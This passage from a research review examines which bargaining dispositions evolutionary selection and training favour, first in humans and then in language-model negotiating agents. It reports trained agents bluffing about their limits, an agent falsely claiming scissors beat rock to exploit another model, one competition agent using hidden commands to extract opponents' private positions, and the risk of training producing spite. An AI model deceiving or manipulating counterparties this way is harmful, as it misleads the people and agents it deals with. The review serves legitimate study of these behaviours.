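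DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this only for a single game and conjecture a similar result for many. With many games, it is less obvious which strategies are more complex. The handshake is one rule, "copy strangers and cooperate with your own kind", while incumbents with fixed actions may need a separate rule for every game. The handshake could therefore be simpler if complexity means the number of game-specific rules, but it is more complex if complexity means the effort of identifying opponents and choosing between equilibria.

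Research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much can depend on such choices. Theorists often represent a strategy as a machine with a limited number of states and measure its complexity by counting them. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are evolutionarily viable. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, counted states too but found that the only evolutionarily stable machine is the one that always defects.

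Volij weighs complexity against payoffs differently from Binmore and Samuelson. In his example, a three-state machine cooperates until its opponent has defected twice, then defects for good. A two-state machine defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates for good. When the two meet, they soon cooperate, so in the long run the two-state machine earns as much against the three-state machine as the three-state machine earns against a copy of itself. But two of the two-state machines defect against each other forever. Volij treats having one fewer state as an advantage in every meeting, so the two-state machine can invade a population of three-state machines. Binmore and Samuelson first compare average payoffs across the whole population and use complexity only to break exact ties. By their standard the two-state machine can't invade, because the rare meetings between newcomers lower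 its average payoff.

Whether the handshake works depends on the same choice. If complexity only breaks ties, the newcomers' gain from meeting each other outweighs it however rarely they meet, and the inefficient population is unstable. If complexity reduces fitness in every meeting, as DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, a small enough group of newcomers fails.

A direct cost does not always lead to defection, however. In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (1993), Schlag made the cost proportional to the number of states and found that permanent defection was the only single strategy that was stable from all nearby starting points. But in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996), Cooper found that a wide range of outcomes could persist. Volij attributes this to Cooper's use of a weaker test, neutral stability,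 rather than to the form of the cost.

Conditional strategies can also survive a direct payoff penalty if they remain useful. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), a small penalty for complexity makes players who follow conditional rules, including punishing defectors, less common, but they can still persist in a mixed population. DiGiovanni and colleagues' calculating players disappear in a single game because all the other players act alike, so there are no differences in behavior to respond to.

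In *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games*, Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson model bargaining between two players who take turns making offers. When two strategies do equally well, the simpler one is favoured. Using a less demanding measure of complexity than counting states, they find that stable strategies lead to immediate agreement. Selection for simplicity can therefore favour efficient bargaining as well as protect inefficient behaviour.

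### General dispositions or local rules

Experiments count against the simplest general disposition, a single aversion to inequality that governs both giving and refusing. Marlowe and colleagues found that people in smaller societies gave less but refused offers no less often, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues found both fair and spiteful people among those who refused. These results could reflect separate dislikes of being ahead and being behind, or different local rules for giving and refusing.

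Berninghaus, Korth and Napel think ultimatum experiments fit their model with or without a lower limit on ε. They see the money people give in dictator games as evidence for a limit, since ε would otherwise fall until nobody gave anything. They also cite an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which some responders refused a fifth of the sum even when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing. Those refusals are hard to explain as a response to bad intentions.

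A stronger test would vary how often people play one game and measure how they behave in another. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to a long series of 95% ultimatum games and 5% dictator games, and others to equal numbers of each. If one disposition has to serve in both games, the first group should eventually give more as dictators than the second. If people learn a local rule for each game, their gifts should not depend on the mix. The experiment would show learning rather than inheritance, but DiGiovanni and colleagues also think their simulation describes learning better than it describes inheritance.

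Unfamiliar games would also help, because someone with a general preference can apply it to a new game and should respond sensibly when the payoffs change, whereas someone with local rules has to borrow one from a game that looks similar. Researchers could change a game's payoffs while keeping its appearance the same, and then do the reverse. They could also increase the number of different games that participants have to play. If complexity costs matter, participants should then rely more on a common principle, even where a tailored rule would earn them slightly more.

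To learn what selection has favoured outside the laboratory, researchers would need to know which games people play. Güth and Napel call for empirical work to narrow down values such as λ. Their 80% threshold means little without an estimate of how often people face a partner who can refuse, rather than one who must take what they are given. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also record how much is at stake in each encounter and how strongly the disposition affects it.

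## Which bargaining dispositions selection favours in artificial agents

Developers can shape how a language model bargains by training it, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, or by prompting it, for example to be aggressive. Prompting fits the indirect approach more closely. A prompt works like an inherited preference because it guides the model's decisions, and people can then copy the prompts that earned the most. Training on payoffs adjusts behaviour directly, so it is more like the fast learning that the indirect approach assumes has finished before selection acts.

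### Training on bargaining payoffs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over Amazon products with a seller that ran on the same model but did not learn. Let B be the most the buyer may pay, C the seller's cost and P the price. When B is above C, a sale earned the buyer its share of the surplus,

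(B − P) / (B − C).

Failing to agree earned 0, and offering more than B earned −1. The seller saw the buyer's offers and messages, but not its budget or private reasoning.

At first the buyer's opening offers were close to its budget. Within 12 rounds of training they were very low, and over the next eight rounds the seller kept walking away. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and sales recovered. By round 60 its opening offers had fallen again, but about 90% of possible sales still went through. On products not used in training, the buyer took 84% of the surplus in completed sales, compared with 24% before training and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

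The early deadlock reflects the trade-off between better terms and failed bargains in Heifetz and Segev's model. But the buyer learned how far it could push one particular seller, as a well-informed payoff maximiser would. It did not acquire a stubborn preference in the sense used here.

The buyer also learned to bluff. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56 but offered $30 and claimed that it could go no higher, and the seller accepted. The reward did not penalise the false claim, and the seller, which was not trained, could not learn to ignore such claims. If sellers were trained too, the bluff might stop working, as costless signals do in Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's model. *EvoEmo* (2025) applies evolutionary search to the emotions that negotiating agents display, which also don't commit an agent to anything, and reports more agreements and larger savings for buyers.

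Liu and colleagues also tested their buyer against a seller prompted to refuse nearly every offer. This seller kept 87% of the surplus in completed sales, while the ordinary seller kept 16%. The ordinary seller completed 92% of possible sales, so it averaged about 15% of the surplus per negotiation. The stubborn seller would match that by completing about 17% of possible sales. Against a GPT-5.4 buyer, which gave the ordinary seller better terms, it would have to complete about 52%. The prompt produced something like a commitment effect, since buyers gave way after repeated refusals. Liu and colleagues did not let sellers copy whichever prompt earned more, so the experiment does not show whether stubborn sellers would spread.

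Other training studies also find that models become tougher when they start out too soft. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models first imitated examples of bargaining, after which buyers opened below their target price in 71% of games. Reinforcement learning then lowered their opening offers further and slowed their concessions. The share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%.

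Toughness is safer for an agent that can turn to someone else. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller that faced several buyers at once. Before training, the seller sold at close to cost and was no more likely than chance to pick the buyer who valued the product most. After training, it approached every buyer, held to a high price and sold to the one with the highest valuation. In one example, it paid $18.75 for a product and sold it for about $32.50. A seller in this position loses little when one buyer refuses, so its firmness may reflect its alternatives more than its disposition.

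Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that reinforcement learning can also make an agent softer. Their models first imitated negotiations by other models, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deals but lost them some of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Liu and colleagues' reward did make that distinction, and their buyer began soft rather than tough. Whether training makes an agent tougher thus seems to depend on how the reward treats failed negotiations and on how tough the agent is at the start.

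Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, without selection. The model that got the largest share of the surplus and the most deals opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and the fewest deals. The models differ in many ways besides toughness, so the tournament cannot isolate its effect, but it gives no evidence that refusing to concede at all is an advantage.

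### When both sides learn

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained agents against copies of themselves. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide 10 coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent, chosen at random, and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first who values the coins more. Each sends a message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, they divide the coins in proportion to their requests. After each round, both see each other's coin values and requests.

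If both agents always ask for all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average payoff of 27.5. If they give all the coins to whichever agent values them more, the average is 50. Under ordinary reinforcement learning on their own payoffs, the agents settled on asking for everything, even though they told each other honestly what the coins were worth. The same happened with every model family that Piche and colleagues tested.

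This is greed rather than stubbornness. In Trust-and-Split, no agent can refuse a division, and in any single round an agent does best by asking for everything, whatever the other agent does. The game is therefore closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a bargain that can fail.

Piche and colleagues then changed the training rule with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action in proportion to its own advantage, A₁. The new rule uses

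A₁ + βγA₂S,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, S is a sum of the first agent's earlier advantages that gives recent ones more weight, γ discounts later rewards and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well, S is positive and training reinforces actions that help the other side. If it has been doing badly, S is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the other side.

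The result is a reciprocal agent, which cooperates with partners who cooperate and retaliates against greedy ones. Piche and colleagues also trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding agents for the total payoff. The average payoffs to the agent named in each row were:

| | Meets a greedy agent | Meets a cooperator | Meets a reciprocal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
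| Cooperator | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal agent | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Piche and colleagues did not let agents reproduce, but the table suggests what would happen if people copied the agents with the highest average payoffs. Greedy agents earn most in a greedy population and reciprocal agents earn most in a reciprocal one, so a few newcomers of another type would not spread in either population. If these were the only two types, reciprocal agents would spread once they made up about 10% of the population. These figures are rough because results varied considerably between training runs, and two of the eight runs with the new rule still produced greedy agents.

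The extra term produced the reciprocal disposition, not selection on payoffs. When Piche and colleagues set β to 0, every run became greedy. Once present, though, the disposition has a commitment effect. A new agent trained against a fixed reciprocal agent learned to cooperate with it, because exploiting it brought no gain. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to itself.

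### Copying the more successful agents

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, came closer to the indirect approach. They prompted ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a population of 12, each agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its total payoff, and each copy replaced a random agent until all had the same attitude.

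With the plainest prompts, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 a round against cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. But cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 against each other. An aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones would therefore outscore every opponent but earn less overall than the rest of the population, averaging 2.09 a round against their 2.87 or so. Selection on total payoff works against such an agent, though selection on beating one's opponent would favour it.

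When all three attitudes were equally common at the start, the aggressive type took over in between 4% and 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt style. A type with no advantage would take over in 33%. Opponents could see only past moves, not attitudes, but 1,000 rounds were usually enough to identify an aggressor. When Willis and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of moves, aggression was harder to recognise and took over more often.

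*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three prompt styles. With equal starting shares and no random moves, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 model-prompt combinations and the neutral type in the other two. When two thirds of agents were aggressive at the start and moves sometimes flipped, the aggressive type took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the combination. This rate exceeded the type's starting share in only three combinations, so most of these takeovers reflect its head start.

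These results may not carry over to bargaining. Being recognised hurts an aggressor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is to defect, but it helps an obstinate player in the 7–3 game, where others give way.

Agents in groups may be unable to single out an aggressor. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of peers with higher payoffs. Agents played in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In one game, each unit contributed returned 2/n to the contributor in a group of n, or 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Selfish agents came to dominate in the larger groups, and total payoffs were low. This fits the case in which others cannot respond to an individual's disposition, but the games involve shared resources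 and risks, not offers that an agent can refuse.

An earlier experiment shows why it is hard to attribute such changes to selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had agents decide how much to give up for others' benefit over 10 generations. The half of each generation with the higher payoffs survived and advised the new agents. Cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but collapsed among those running on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cause may be how each model writes new strategies rather than which agents survived.

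### Competition for users

A business that chooses a negotiating agent may care about more than the price it gets. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Another model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness).

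Warm agents reached more deals. They got less out of each deal than colder agents, but in negotiations over several issues their extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached, but reduced the total value created. They did not differ significantly in how often they reached a deal. Toughness on terms therefore need not reduce the number of deals, as long as the agent is not also cold.

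The ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, so the agent that claimed the most value did not win overall. That agent used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for satisfaction. The overall winner prepared at length before negotiating and reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for satisfaction.

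Vaccaro and colleagues did not make copies of the successful agents, and participants used their own judgement to revise their prompts after trying them out. The competition so far shows which dispositions users might choose under given criteria, but not which would survive repeated selection. If users copied only the agents that claimed the most value, the agent that extracted its opponents' secrets would spread, at least until others learned to resist it.

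### Whether training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This is narrower than a willingness to sacrifice some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's, which could also be a means of winning. The paper suggests that spite might arise if harming others is the best way to succeed in training, if a system infers spite from human preferences, or if training generalises badly. It therefore advises developers not to select agents on relative performance when several agents interact.

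The training experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues don't test this. Both use methods based on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares an agent's payoff with its own payoffs in other attempts at the same task, not with its opponent's payoff. Hurting an opponent therefore doesn't improve the comparison. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the buyer earned nothing from a failed sale, however much the seller lost.

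Piche and colleagues' table suggests how much relative scoring might matter. In a reciprocal population, a greedy newcomer earns 30.0, while its partner earns 26.2 and most others earn 41.6. The newcomer would come out ahead if more than about three quarters of the comparisons that decided its success were with its partner.

Removing all willingness to harm an opponent would also have a drawback, because the reciprocal agents resisted exploitation by retaliating. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore lists as an open question how to avoid reinforcing vengefulness without making AI systems incapable of deterrence.

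### Experiments that would test the theory

None of these studies applies selection to stubborn preferences while varying whether opponents can see them. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment offers a template, although its agents solved arithmetic problems rather than bargained. It started with 20 agents that differed only in their prompts. New agents, with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt. Where wrong answers were costly, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where agents paid for each word or part of a word they produced, accuracy fell to 10%, because selection favoured terse agents, which made more mistakes.

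In a control group where copying ignored success, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. Chance could explain the rise, but it might also reflect a bias in how the model rewrites prompts. Akdeniz and van Veelen raised the same problem of biased mutation in models of the ultimatum game.

In the 7–3 game, researchers could prompt each of several hundred agents either to insist on 7 or to earn as much as possible. They would first need to check that agents told to earn as much as possible give way when they know their opponent will demand 7. If all agents could read their opponents' prompts, about 48% should become obstinate, and payoffs should average 3.6, compared with 4.2 if prompts were hidden. Researchers could then let a model rewrite the prompts. If prompts can express any preference over outcomes and all agents can read them, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result implies that only a population averaging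 5 can be stable. If prompts can also tell agents to treat outsiders differently, Herold and Kuzmics's result allows averages anywhere between 3 and 5.

The ultimatum game could separate commitment from spite. Language models already behave much like people in it. Without any selection, simulated proposers in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) offered 41 out of 100 on average, and responders often refused low offers. Researchers could copy the better-paid responders under three conditions and record the smallest offer each responder would accept. In a large population where refusals are secret, that minimum should fall towards 0. If proposers can see past refusals, it should stay well above 0. In closed groups of five where only each group's best performers are copied, it should settle near 20 even if refusals are secret.

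Afterwards, each surviving agent could meet a stranger whose payoff it can reduce by giving up some of its own, in a setting where rank no longer counts. A spiteful agent would still make that sacrifice to harm the stranger, while an agent that had only learned to win would leave the stranger alone.
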